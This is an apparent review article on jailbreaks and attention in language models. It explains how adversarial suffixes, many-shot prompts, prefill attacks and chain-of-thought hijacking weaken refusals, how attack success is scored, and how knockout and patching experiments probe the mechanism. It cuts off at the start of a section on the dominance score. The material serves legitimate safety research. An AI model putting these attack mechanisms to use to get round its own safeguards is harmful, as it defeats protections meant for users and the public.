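# Attention manipulation in language models: jailbreaks, defences and instruction steering

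## How attention works in a chat model, and how jailbreaks are measured

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, based on everything written so far. It then picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Attention is the part of this computation that sets how much each earlier piece affects the next one. Attention manipulation means deliberately changing how much each piece counts, either through the input text or by editing the numbers inside the model while it runs.

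Attackers manipulate a model's attention to produce jailbreaks, which are inputs or interventions that make a safety-trained model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Developers manipulate the same attention calculation to make a model follow an instruction it would otherwise neglect, a practice called attention steering.

### Tokens, heads and the residual stream

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to each token's vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

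Within each layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a feed-forward network processes each token separately, and attention moves information between tokens. Attention is the only part of the model that does this, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* Each layer splits this work among attention heads, which run in parallel and each compute their own attention weights. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total. The largest model in the same family has 16,128.

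A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query and key settle how strongly two tokens match, and the value carries the information that passes between them. To update token i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key of token j and divides by the square root of d, the length of the key vector. The result is the attention logit z_ij, the raw score for that pair. A causal mask excludes every token that comes after i. The softmax function then turns the remaining logits into attention weights between 0 and 1:

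a_ij = exp(z_ij) / Σ_t exp(z_it)

For instance, three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so they get 67%, 24% and 9% of the attention. The head's output for token i is the average of the value vectors, weighted by these percentages. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the whole operation in matrix form as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens.

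### What the model receives in a chat

A chat model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens. The system prompt, which contains instructions from the developer or operator, usually comes first, though some models run without one by default. Fixed formatting tokens, called chat template tokens, mark where each turn starts and ends, and the last of them come immediately before the model's answer.

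*AttnGCG* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2024) divides a conversation under attack into five parts, in this order: system prompt, user's request, adversarial suffix, template separator and answer. An adversarial suffix is text that an attacker finds by automated search and appends to a request to prevent refusal. In Llama-2-Chat, the separator is a short marker that closes the user's instruction.

The order matters because the model computes the first token of its answer from the vector of the last template token. Information about the request can affect this first token only if attention carries it to that vector, either directly or through tokens in between.

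A model trained only to continue web text has no particular tendency to decline harmful requests, so developers train it further to refuse them. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards answers that people prefer. Another, direct preference optimisation, trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual result as a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. This training adjusts the model's existing numbers, which can include the matrices that produce queries and keys, rather than adding a separate filter. The model has to work out each refusal afresh from its input, so other text in that input can interfere.

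### Dilution and odds

For a given head and attending token, Z is the softmax denominator, the sum of the exponentiated logits. The attention mass of a span of text, such as the system prompt, is the sum of the attention weights on its tokens. This equals the span's share of Z, so if the context is divided into spans, their masses sum to one.

Now insert new tokens whose exponentiated logits add up to Z_added. If the old logits stay as they were, the span's contribution does not change, while the total grows from Z_orig to Z_orig + Z_added:

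new mass = old mass × Z_orig / (Z_orig + Z_added)

Srivastava and Panda (2026) prove this as a lemma in *Attention Is Where You Attack* and base an attack on it. If Z_added is three times Z_orig, every old span keeps a quarter of its original attention. A system prompt that had 8% of the attention falls to 2%, and the new tokens receive 75%.

The number of new tokens matters only through the sum of their exponentiated logits. A token whose logit is 5 higher than another's gets as much attention as about 148 copies of the weaker one, so a short string can take more attention than pages of ordinary prose. New tokens also reduce attention to all the old text by the same factor, including both the system prompt and the user's request. Dilution in a single head therefore cannot by itself explain why a model neglects its safety instructions but still answers the question. For that to happen, some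 heads or layers have to behave differently from others.

The formula simplifies what happens in a real model. Inserted text moves later tokens to new positions, and from the second layer on it also changes the vectors from which their queries and keys are computed, so the old logits change too.

The other rule concerns a change to the logits themselves. Suppose someone adds a constant B to the logit of every token in a span. Each of those exponentials grows by a factor of e^B, as Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, note, and the rest stay put. The span's odds, meaning its mass m divided by the mass everywhere else, therefore also grow by e^B:

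new mass = m·e^B / (m·e^B + 1 − m)

A span with 10% of the attention has odds of 1 to 9. A bias of B = ln 5 (about 1.61) multiplies those odds by 5, giving 5 to 9, and raises the span's share to 5/14, or 35.7%. The same bias raises a 1% share to only 4.8%, but it raises a 60% share to 88.2%, which cuts the share left for the other text from 40% to 11.8%. A fixed bias therefore adds little attention in a head where the span has almost none, and can take most of the attention away from the other text in a head where the span already has a large share.

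The ratios between the attention weights of tokens inside the span don't change. Subtracting B from every logit outside the span gives the same weights as adding B to every logit inside it, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

### Attention sinks

In many heads, most of the attention goes to the first token of the input, whatever that token is. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks, a name introduced in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). In that paper's measurements of 256 sequences, each 4,096 tokens long, the last token often gave more than half of its attention to the first token in all but the bottom two layers.

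Larger models seem to focus more attention on the first token. Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B give the first token at least 80% of their attention on average, compared with 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

The first token is often a special start marker with no meaning of its own, but an ordinary word can also act as the attention sink. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's key in Llama 3 8B is unusually short but lies at a small angle to the queries of later tokens, which has an effect like adding a constant bonus to that token's logit.

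Su and colleagues set out a widely discussed explanation. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. Attending to the first token is harmless if that token's value vector is small, since the head then adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Google's Gemma 7B that fits this description. It attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker, whose value vector is the smallest in the sequence.

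They also argue that sinks keep deep models from blending their tokens too much. When they swapped one word in a prompt ("greatest" for "best"), the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if they had removed the start marker. The two accounts are compatible. A model can come to rely heavily on its sink. In one small model trained with the marker always in first place, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

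Raw attention percentages are therefore hard to interpret. A token contributes its attention weight times its value vector, so a sink with 80% of the attention may affect the output less than an instruction with 5%. If the sink holds 80%, a system prompt with 8% has two-fifths of the remaining attention. Inserted tokens must also outscore the sink to dilute the system prompt. Su and colleagues also review newer designs that shrink or remove sinks, including gated attention and modified softmax, so the same percentage may mean different things in different architectures.

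### Scoring an attack

The standard measure of a jailbreak method is its attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests for which a scorer counts the attack as successful. This rate depends heavily on the choice of scorer.

The oldest scorer, which also takes the least compute, checks responses for refusal phrases. It came into wide use with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the method in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that uses gradients to search for adversarial suffixes. An attack counts as successful if the response contains none of the phrases on a fixed list. The list in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) includes "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", but also "illegal", "OpenAI" and "Hello!", so a fully compliant answer that contains the word "illegal" would count as a refusal.

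The rule can also count a harmless response as a successful jailbreak, which is the more troublesome error. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) give the example of a model asked for an advertisement urging children to eat laundry detergent. The model instead warns parents about the dangers. The warning contains none of the listed phrases, so the rule records a successful jailbreak. Mazeika and colleagues also found that changing how many tokens the model generates can move keyword scores by up to 30%.

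A second approach asks another language model whether the response fulfils the request. A third trains a classifier to judge this, as Mazeika and colleagues did by fine-tuning Llama 2 13B. Their classifier counts an attack as successful if the tested model exhibited the requested behaviour or clearly tried to, so malicious code counts even if it would never run. This separates a model's willingness from its competence, which is sensible for studying refusal, but a high success rate is therefore weak evidence of how much real harm the answers could do.

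Wang and colleagues ran GCG on 100 harmful requests against seven open models and scored the results both by keywords and with OpenAI's GPT-4 as a judge.

| Model | GCG success by keywords | GCG success by GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B | 47% | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 50% | 42% |
| Gemma-2B-it | 93% | 73% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 90% | 63% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 95% | 94% |
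| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 93% | 83% |
| Average | 74.1% | 64.3% |

They attribute the gap to incomplete answers and late refusals, where a model begins agreeably and then declines. The gap averages ten points but varies widely between models. Gemma-7B looks almost as easy to break as Mistral-7B when measured by keywords, but their scores from the judge differ by 31 points.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 identified jailbreaks more accurately than the keyword rule. It compared six scorers with the majority vote of three experts on 300 examples. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 90.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the harmless responses as jailbreaks. The keyword rule agreed 56.0% of the time and wrongly flagged 64.2%. The HarmBench classifier fell in between, agreeing 78.3% of the time and wrongly flagging 26.8%.

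A formula from Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, shows what such errors do to a reported rate:

expected score = (share of real successes caught) × true rate + (share of failures wrongly flagged) × (1 − true rate)

With the JailbreakBench error rates, an attack that succeeds on 20% of requests would score about 70% when judged by keywords and 26% when judged by GPT-4. False positives inflate the score most when an attack is weak, because there are more failures to miscount as successes.

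The 90% figure does not hold for every judge or attack. When Davis and colleagues kept the judging instructions fixed and changed only the judge model, the reported success rate of one GCG variant ranged from 6% to 88%. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested scorers on 596 human-labelled responses. The trained classifier identified 97.4% of the real successes, but about one in six of its positives was wrong. Three general-purpose judges produced few false positives but identified only 6% to 65% of the successes.

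*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the bleakest result. It checked automated judges against 6,642 human labels and found that they did little better than chance. The annotators saw only responses that one judge had already flagged as harmful. This excludes the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so the result probably understates how well judges do on all outputs. The sample is still a fair one for estimating how many flagged jailbreaks had really succeeded, and the annotators rated only 1,437 of the flagged responses, about 22%, as harmful.

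Scorers seem to match human labels more often when their judging is more structured. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six scorers on 400 labelled responses. JADES, which breaks the request into sub-questions and grades the response on each, did best, matching the human labels 92.3% of the time. StrongREJECT, which checks for refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, matched them 89.5% of the time, and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. The 400 responses come from the team that built JADES, as Mu acknowledges, but JADES also came first on a second dataset from a different team.

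Then there is the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which GCG scored 31% and a rival method 89%. GCG got one response per request, while the rival got the best of 392. With that many attempts, a request that succeeds 1% of the time will succeed at least once with a probability of 98%. They also sent Llama 2 7B a set of unmodified requests, 50 times each at a setting that makes its output very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once with no attack at all. (Some of those requests were fairly innocuous, which helps.)

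Research on attention and jailbreaks uses a mixture of these measures, so comparing success rates across papers is risky. Srivastava and Panda, for example, score their attack by refusal phrases and describe this as HarmBench's default, although the HarmBench paper proposes the trained classifier. Comparisons are much more reliable when one team runs both attacks on the same model, with the same scorer and number of tries. Even then, an attack that makes the model's output stranger can gain a few points from the scorer's mistakes.

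## What happens to attention during a jailbreak

Most jailbreaks leave the harmful request in the prompt and surround it with other text. One explanation for their success is that the added text draws the model's attention away from the request, which then fails to trigger a refusal. The model must still attend to the request closely enough to answer it, which complicates this explanation, but several groups have measured a drop in attention to harmful text during successful attacks.

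### Attention slipping

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, gave this drop its name. They take the last token of the input and add up its attention weights on the harmful request. They do this once with the jailbreak text around the request and once without it, and divide:

attention rate = attention mass on the request with the jailbreak text / attention mass on the request alone

A rate of 1 means the jailbreak text made no difference, while a rate of 0.3 means the request kept 30% of its original attention. Every head in every layer has its own rate, so each model has a distribution of hundreds of rates.

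The experiments used 100 requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests released with GCG, and four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from Google, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. In the GCG experiment, the search revised the suffix over 2,000 steps while keeping its length at 60 tokens. In Google's Gemma2-9B, the median attention rate fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. The rates in the other three models also fell.

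The suffix has the same number of tokens throughout, so the fall from 0.8 to 0.3 must be due to the particular tokens the search chose. The dilution rule gives a rough idea of the size of the change. If the old logits stay the same, the suffix's exponentiated logits add up to a quarter of the old total at a rate of 0.8, and 2.3 times the old total at a rate of 0.3. In a typical head, then, the search made the suffix compete for attention about nine times more strongly.

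Hu and colleagues also tested AutoDAN, which evolves fluent jailbreak prompts, and many-shot jailbreaking, which puts invented conversations with a compliant assistant before the request. Neither produces a clear series of prompts from failure to success, so the researchers made one from finished jailbreaks. They masked a random 100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% or 0% of the jailbreak text by replacing it with the letter "x". The less they masked, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received. GCG prompts behaved the same way.

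Masking also keeps the length roughly constant, but a row of x's is a weak control. It removes the meaning of the jailbreak text as well as its effect on attention, so we would expect the attack to fail whichever explanation of jailbreaks is right. Coherent, harmless text of the same length would be a better control, but the experiment didn't include it. If such text lowered the attention rate just as far and the model still refused, reduced attention could not be the whole explanation.

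The same problem affects another result. Hu and colleagues applied two existing defences that alter the prompt, SmoothLLM (which makes random changes to the input) and Token Highlighter (which weakens the tokens that seem most important to the jailbreak). Stronger settings reduced the attack success rate and brought attention back to the request, but they also damaged the jailbreak text in other ways.

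Hu and colleagues then built a defence, Attention Sharpening, that concentrates attention on fewer tokens. They suggest that it could work even if attention is concentrated on the jailbreak text, because the model might then fail to give an on-topic harmful answer. If so, drawing attention away from the request helps an attacker only up to a point, or only in some heads. The median attention rate can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it counts a head where the request's share of attention falls from 0.2% to 0.06% as much as one where it falls from 20% to 6%.

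### Attention to sensitive words

In *Feint and Attack*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2024) compared five published attacks on two sizes of Llama 2, using the 520 requests in AdvBench. They treated verbs and nouns as the sensitive words and averaged the attention on these tokens over all layers, heads and steps of the answer. GPT-4o was one of their judges.

| Attack | Attention per sensitive token, 7B | Success, 7B | Attention per sensitive token, 13B | Success, 13B |
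|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.0096 | 12% | 0.0092 | 15% |
| TAP | 0.0089 | 23% | 0.0091 | 29% |
| DeepInception | 0.0087 | 28% | 0.0085 | 27% |
| ReNeLLM | 0.0070 | 43% | 0.0072 | 67% |
| BaitAttack | 0.0053 | 65% | 0.0048 | 86% |

The attacks that succeed more often leave less attention on the sensitive words, with one small exception in the larger model. But differences in prompt length could produce this whole pattern, and Pu and colleagues do not adjust for them. Attention weights sum to one, so the average weight per token in a context of n tokens is 1/n. That is 0.0096 for 104 tokens and 0.0048 for 208, which matches the range in the table. If the model spread its attention evenly, doubling the prompt length would halve the score.

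The lower score could also be an effect of a successful jailbreak rather than its cause. The score is averaged over every step of the answer, and each new token takes some attention away from the prompt. Compliant answers are usually longer than refusals, so they might score lower because of their length.

The defence in the same paper relies on entropy, a measure of how widely a head spreads its attention:

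entropy = −Σ_j a_ij log a_ij

Entropy is zero if one token gets all the attention and highest if every token gets the same share. Pu and colleagues reason that a jailbreak disperses attention, so they compute a risk score from the average entropy plus a weighted second term, which they call conditional entropy but also calculate from the attention weights. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system adds a warning to the prompt that tells the model to look for harmful content before answering.

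Against nine attacks on Llama 2 7B, the defence cut the average success rate from 44.6% to 1.7%. A written reminder to behave safely, with no attention measurement, cut it to 3.4%. On Llama 3 8B, the defence cut the rate from 42.0% to 1.0%, and the reminder cut it to 1.4%. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from warning the model, and the entropy score mainly determines when to warn it. The score could still be useful if it spared ordinary users the warning, but the defence results cover only attacks. Long harmless prompts might well trigger the defence, because the score's second term sums over every token in the prompt without correcting for length.

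### Attention as reasoning grows longer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that more reasoning can make refusals less reliable if the reasoning concerns something else, although developers had hoped it would make them more reliable. The attack gives a model a harmless puzzle to work through before it reaches the harmful request. In tests on 100 requests from HarmBench, it succeeded 94% to 100% of the time against four commercial models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

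They studied the mechanism in Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. They found a direction in its residual stream that separates harmful instructions from harmless ones. Removing this direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it lowered compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%, so the direction influences refusal. They then cut the puzzle reasoning to six lengths between 1,000 and 47,000 tokens. With longer reasoning, harmful requests produced a weaker signal along this direction, especially in the later layers, while the signal from harmless requests changed little.

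For attention, they used a ratio that avoids the trouble with length:

attention ratio = attention mass on the harmful request / attention mass on the puzzle's text in the prompt

The request and the puzzle are both in the prompt and stay the same while the reasoning grows. Within one head, extra reasoning tokens dilute the attention on both by the same factor, so dilution doesn't change the ratio between them. The average ratio still fell by 17%, from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000, so the model's attention shifted slightly from the request towards the puzzle. The attention measurements cover only the short end of the range over which Zhao and colleagues tracked the refusal signal.

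They next tested whether the heads whose attention shifted matter for refusal. They selected the heads in layers 15 to 35 whose attention ratio fell most consistently as reasoning grew. Removing these heads weakened the refusal signal more than removing the same number of random heads, and removing those in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than removing the later ones. (The text gives the number of heads removed as 60, but the figure captions give 6.)

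The random-head control shows that the damage doesn't come simply from removing parts of the model. But the experiment measured the internal signal, so it doesn't establish how often the model would have complied. Ablation also removes everything a head does, so it can show that a head supports refusal without showing that the head's shift in attention weakens refusal during the attack. Restoring those heads' attention to the request while keeping the long reasoning in place would test that directly.

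Longer reasoning does not always weaken refusal. When Zhao and colleagues attacked GPT-5-mini at minimal, low and high reasoning effort, they succeeded 72%, 76% and 68% of the time, with no steady trend. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on harmful aims that they had to infer from a long context, and found that more reasoning effort improved refusal to a limited extent. The content of the reasoning probably matters more than its length. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) is consistent with this. Among 100 attempts, the successful ones had less attention on harmful words in the prompt than the failed ones, but more on harmful words in the reasoning.

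### Separating lost attention from length

Long inputs can change a model's behaviour even without an attack. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that padding shifted the refusal rates of AI agents unpredictably, and in some models raised them considerably. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a system prompt meant to resist jailbreaks became less effective as padding grew, until the model did worse with the system prompt than without it. So when a longer prompt coincides with less attention to the request and a successful jailbreak, the reduced attention may not be the cause of the jailbreak.

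The most careful attempt to separate these factors is *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), which studies guardrails. These are models that screen text for a chat system and label it safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* tested 15 guardrail configurations on harmful passages in inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. One condition filled the space around the passage with harmless text from Wikipedia, and the other repeated the harmful passage until the input reached the same length.

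With harmless filler, the guardrails caught 76% of the harmful passages at the shortest length and 25% at the longest. With repetition, the rate fell only from 85% to 68%. Length alone therefore lowers detection somewhat, but the shrinking share of harmful text lowers it much more. Consistent with this, in the six guardrails whose attention was measured, harmless filler cut the attention mass on the harmful passage by a factor of 3 to 5, whereas repetition slightly increased it. Attention and detection remained correlated (0.56) after Chen and colleagues adjusted for length.

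They then multiplied the attention on the harmful passage by 2, 4 and 8 in a small set of heads that consistently pick out such passages. Detection rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 percentage points, respectively. Doing the same in an equal number of random heads lowered it by at most 0.3 points. This is good evidence that attention to harmful text affects the verdict. But the gain is small compared with the loss of about 50 points from dilution, so attention in these few heads seems to explain only part of the failure.

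A guardrail is also an easier case than a chat model, because it fails whenever it overlooks the harmful passage. A chat model that completely overlooked the passage would not refuse, but it would also have no harmful request to answer.

### What the jailbreak text contributes

Measuring attention to the request doesn't show what information a head picks up from the jailbreak text instead. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, measured this in Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B, using pairs of prompts in which the model refused the plain request but complied with the attacked version. Only 176 pairs for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2 met this condition, out of roughly 10,000 attack samples.

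They first identified heads that push towards refusal when the request comes without a jailbreak, then separated those whose push weakened under attack from those whose push strengthened. For each head, they multiplied the attention weight on every token by how far that token's value vector pushes towards refusal. Adding up these products separately for the request and the jailbreak text shows how much of the head's output comes from each.

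The request's tokens contributed about the same in both groups of heads. The difference came from the jailbreak text, which pushed the first group away from refusal by a median of about 1.5 standard deviations and the second group towards it by about the same amount. On this account, the jailbreak text works against refusal in certain heads, as well as taking attention from the request. The two effects can occur together, since a head must attend to the jailbreak text to pick up its signal against refusal.

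Yin and colleagues also tested whether these heads affect behaviour. When they pushed the outputs of eight heads from the first group away from refusal, Llama 3 8B went from refusing nearly every plain harmful request to complying with 95% of them. When they did the same to 21 random heads, it complied with only 4%. Because they changed the heads' outputs and not the attention weights, the experiment shows that disabling a few heads is enough for a jailbreak, but not that a loss of attention disables them.

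### Do attention weights explain behaviour?

Researchers debated a general version of this problem before chat models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) objected to the habit of highlighting the words with the most attention and presenting them as the reason for a model's output. They mainly studied models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word.

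The first test compared attention with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is removed. The correlations were mostly weak. On film reviews, attention had a correlation of about 0.37 with a gradient-based measure, compared with about 0.65 in a simpler model that processed each word separately.

Jain and Wallace's second test changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to the word "waste". They found a very different set of weights, with the most attention on "was", that gave practically the same prediction. Shuffling the weights often made little difference as well. They argued that if several incompatible attention patterns lead to the same output, none of them can be trusted as the reason for it.

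In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but rejected the second argument. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with all its others, so weights substituted by hand don't show what the model itself could have done. An alternative pattern also doesn't disprove the original one, because attention may provide one explanation among several. They pointed out that some of the tasks hardly needed attention. On one news dataset, forcing the model to attend equally to all words lowered its score only from 0.964 to 0.960.

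They also tested whether the learned weights carry useful information by training a simple model that sees each word in isolation and combines the words using fixed weights. On film reviews, the model scored 0.905 with weights from the trained recurrent network, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights trained to differ from the originals while preserving the predictions. But on one medical dataset, those alternative weights worked just as well as the originals.

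Neither side's results transfer directly to jailbreaks. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the dispute was largely about classifiers that do not generate text. In a chat model, attention has to matter somewhere, because only attention moves information between tokens.

But one reason for Jain and Wallace's weak correlations applies even more strongly to chat models. In a recurrent network, the vector for each word already contains information about its neighbours, so attention to a position is not the same as attention to the word there. A chat model mixes information between tokens again in every layer, so by the later layers the vectors of the suffix and the chat template tokens can contain a good deal of information about the request. The last token can then get this information from those vectors without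 attending to the request directly, and a low attention rate in those layers may overstate how much the model has lost.

The useful experiments on jailbreaks are therefore those that change the model's attention without changing the prompt. If lost attention is why the model fails to refuse, restoring it should bring back the refusal, and taking the same amount of attention away from a harmful request with no jailbreak should stop the model from refusing. Researchers have run such experiments on adversarial suffixes.

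## How an adversarial suffix dominates the tokens before the answer

GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its answer with an affirmative phrase. The result is usually an unreadable string, and the standard search doesn't take attention into account. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found that these suffixes still work through attention. The attack depends on attention carrying information from the suffix to the chat template tokens just before the answer.

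### Suffixes that work on many requests

Most of the experiments used Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. The researchers ran GCG 300 times, each against a single harmful request, and added suffixes from intermediate steps of those searches for a total of about 1,200. They paired these with 741 harmful requests, 520 from AdvBench and 221 from StrongREJECT, which gave nearly 900,000 prompts. StrongREJECT's trained classifier graded the answers from 0 to 1. A grade of 0.65 or more counted as a success and 0.35 or less as a failure.

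A suffix's universality is the share of the 741 requests on which it succeeds. Each search used only one request, but most of the resulting suffixes worked on more than 2% of them, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The team also made 100 suffixes each for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B to check some of the results on other models.

### Blocking attention to the suffix

Ben-Tov and colleagues used attention knockout to find out which attention links matter. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to study how models retrieve facts. Attention knockout sets the attention logit between two chosen tokens to minus infinity. This makes the attention weight zero, so the later token gets nothing directly from the earlier one. The prompt and the model's learned parameters stay the same.

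Researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked one later group of tokens at a time from attending to the suffix, in every layer. Nearly all the jailbreaks failed when the template tokens could not attend to the suffix, but only some failed when the opening words of the answer could not.

The first result makes sense because the first token of the answer depends on the vector of the last template token. If the template tokens can't attend to the suffix, their vectors are almost the same as they would be without it. The model therefore starts its answer much as it would for the plain request, usually with a refusal.

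The more informative runs fixed how the answer began. When it began with blank space, punctuation or a single affirmative word, nearly all the attacks still failed under knockout. With a full affirmative opening, the failure rate stayed above 60% for most suffixes. The answer's tokens could still attend to the suffix in these runs, so the information that reaches the template tokens must affect more than the first few words.

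However, when knockout blocks attention to the suffix, softmax redistributes that attention among the remaining tokens. If the suffix had an attention mass of m in some head, every other weight in that head grows by a factor of 1/(1 − m), or 2.5 if m is 60%. Blocking the suffix therefore removes its information and increases attention to the request, and the experiment can't show which of the two brings back the refusal.

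### Copying attention outputs into a failed attack

Patching tests the same link in the other direction, by copying part of the computation from one run into another. Ben-Tov and colleagues made 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request. They reran each failed attack with the attention outputs from the successful one at the template tokens, in every layer. This made the jailbreak succeed in most pairs. Patching the start of the answer as well helped slightly, and most of the gain came from the first few tokens.

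The patch copies more than the suffix's contribution, because an attention output combines information from all earlier tokens. It reproduces the template tokens' vectors completely, since these tokens start out identical in both runs and the feed-forward layers process each token separately, leaving the attention outputs as the only source of difference. The patched answer must therefore begin with the same token as the successful one. But in the knockout runs, an affirmative first word wasn't enough to rescue a jailbreak, so the template tokens probably pass on more than the choice of first word.

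This suggests how a model can neglect a request enough not to refuse it but still answer it. In a patched run, the template tokens carry information from a successful attack, but the answer tokens can still attend to the request and draw on its content. Whether the model refuses may depend mainly on the template tokens, while what it writes may depend mainly on the later tokens. Researchers could test this directly by blocking the answer tokens from attending to the request.

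### Why a few tokens matter so much

Part of the explanation lies in safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that it mostly changes how a model begins its answers, a weakness they call shallow safety alignment. They took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base models, which have had no safety training. At each position in the answer, they measured the gap between the two models' predictions by the KL divergence, summed over every possible next token v:

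KL divergence = Σ_v p_trained(v) × log(p_trained(v) / p_base(v))

The divergence between the trained model and the base model is zero if each token has the same probability under both. It was much larger for the first few tokens of the harmful answer than for later ones, so after those first tokens, the trained model continues the answer much as the base model would.

The base models also gave far fewer harmful answers when the researchers started those answers with a stock refusal phrase. For base Llama 2 7B, the share of requests that got harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its aim by making models likely to start their answers with such phrases.

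Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training tends to take this shortcut. When a model learns to imitate a refusal, the training signal on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. An opening word with a probability of 1% gets a signal of 0.99, and a later word with a probability of 99% gets 0.01. They prove that the signal becomes very small at later positions if the base model is nearly certain how a refusal continues. But in the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities levelled off at around 0.5, where the signal is still half its maximum. The argument is therefore a better explanation of why training favours early tokens than of why later ones change so little.

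Qi and colleagues give another reason, which applies to reinforcement learning. The model is rewarded for answers it writes itself, and once it reliably begins with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening. Training then has little chance to penalise the text that would follow such an opening.

GCG exploits this weakness by optimising the suffix to make an affirmative opening more likely. To test whether deeper training would help, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. The table shows attack success rates before and after this fine-tuning.

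| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The fine-tuning stopped almost all of the attacks that supply an opening, but GCG kept between a quarter and a half of its success rate. This fits the knockout results, in which the suffix did more than produce an affirmative start.

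Newer models still have this weakness. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that supplying the start of an answer weakened refusals across 50 open-weight models, and that larger models were generally no more resistant. Training can suppress unsafe text later in the answer, though. A method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) did so at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard direct preference optimisation.

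Shallow training explains why the start of the answer matters, and other work suggests that the template tokens just before it matter too. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that several safety-trained models rely heavily on information gathered at these tokens when deciding whether to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this holds even deep into an answer. If someone inserts the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer, the model's internal signs of recognising harm are much clearer at those tokens than in the surrounding text.

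Refusal can fail at the template tokens even without an adversarial suffix. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from a reasoning model's internal state. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply at the template tokens that end the reasoning. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop.

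### The dominance score

Knockout and patching show that the link between the suffix and the template tokens matters, but they don't measure how strong it is. Attention sinks show that attention mass is a poor measure of that strength, so Ben-Tov and colleagues measured what each token adds to the attention output at the last template token.

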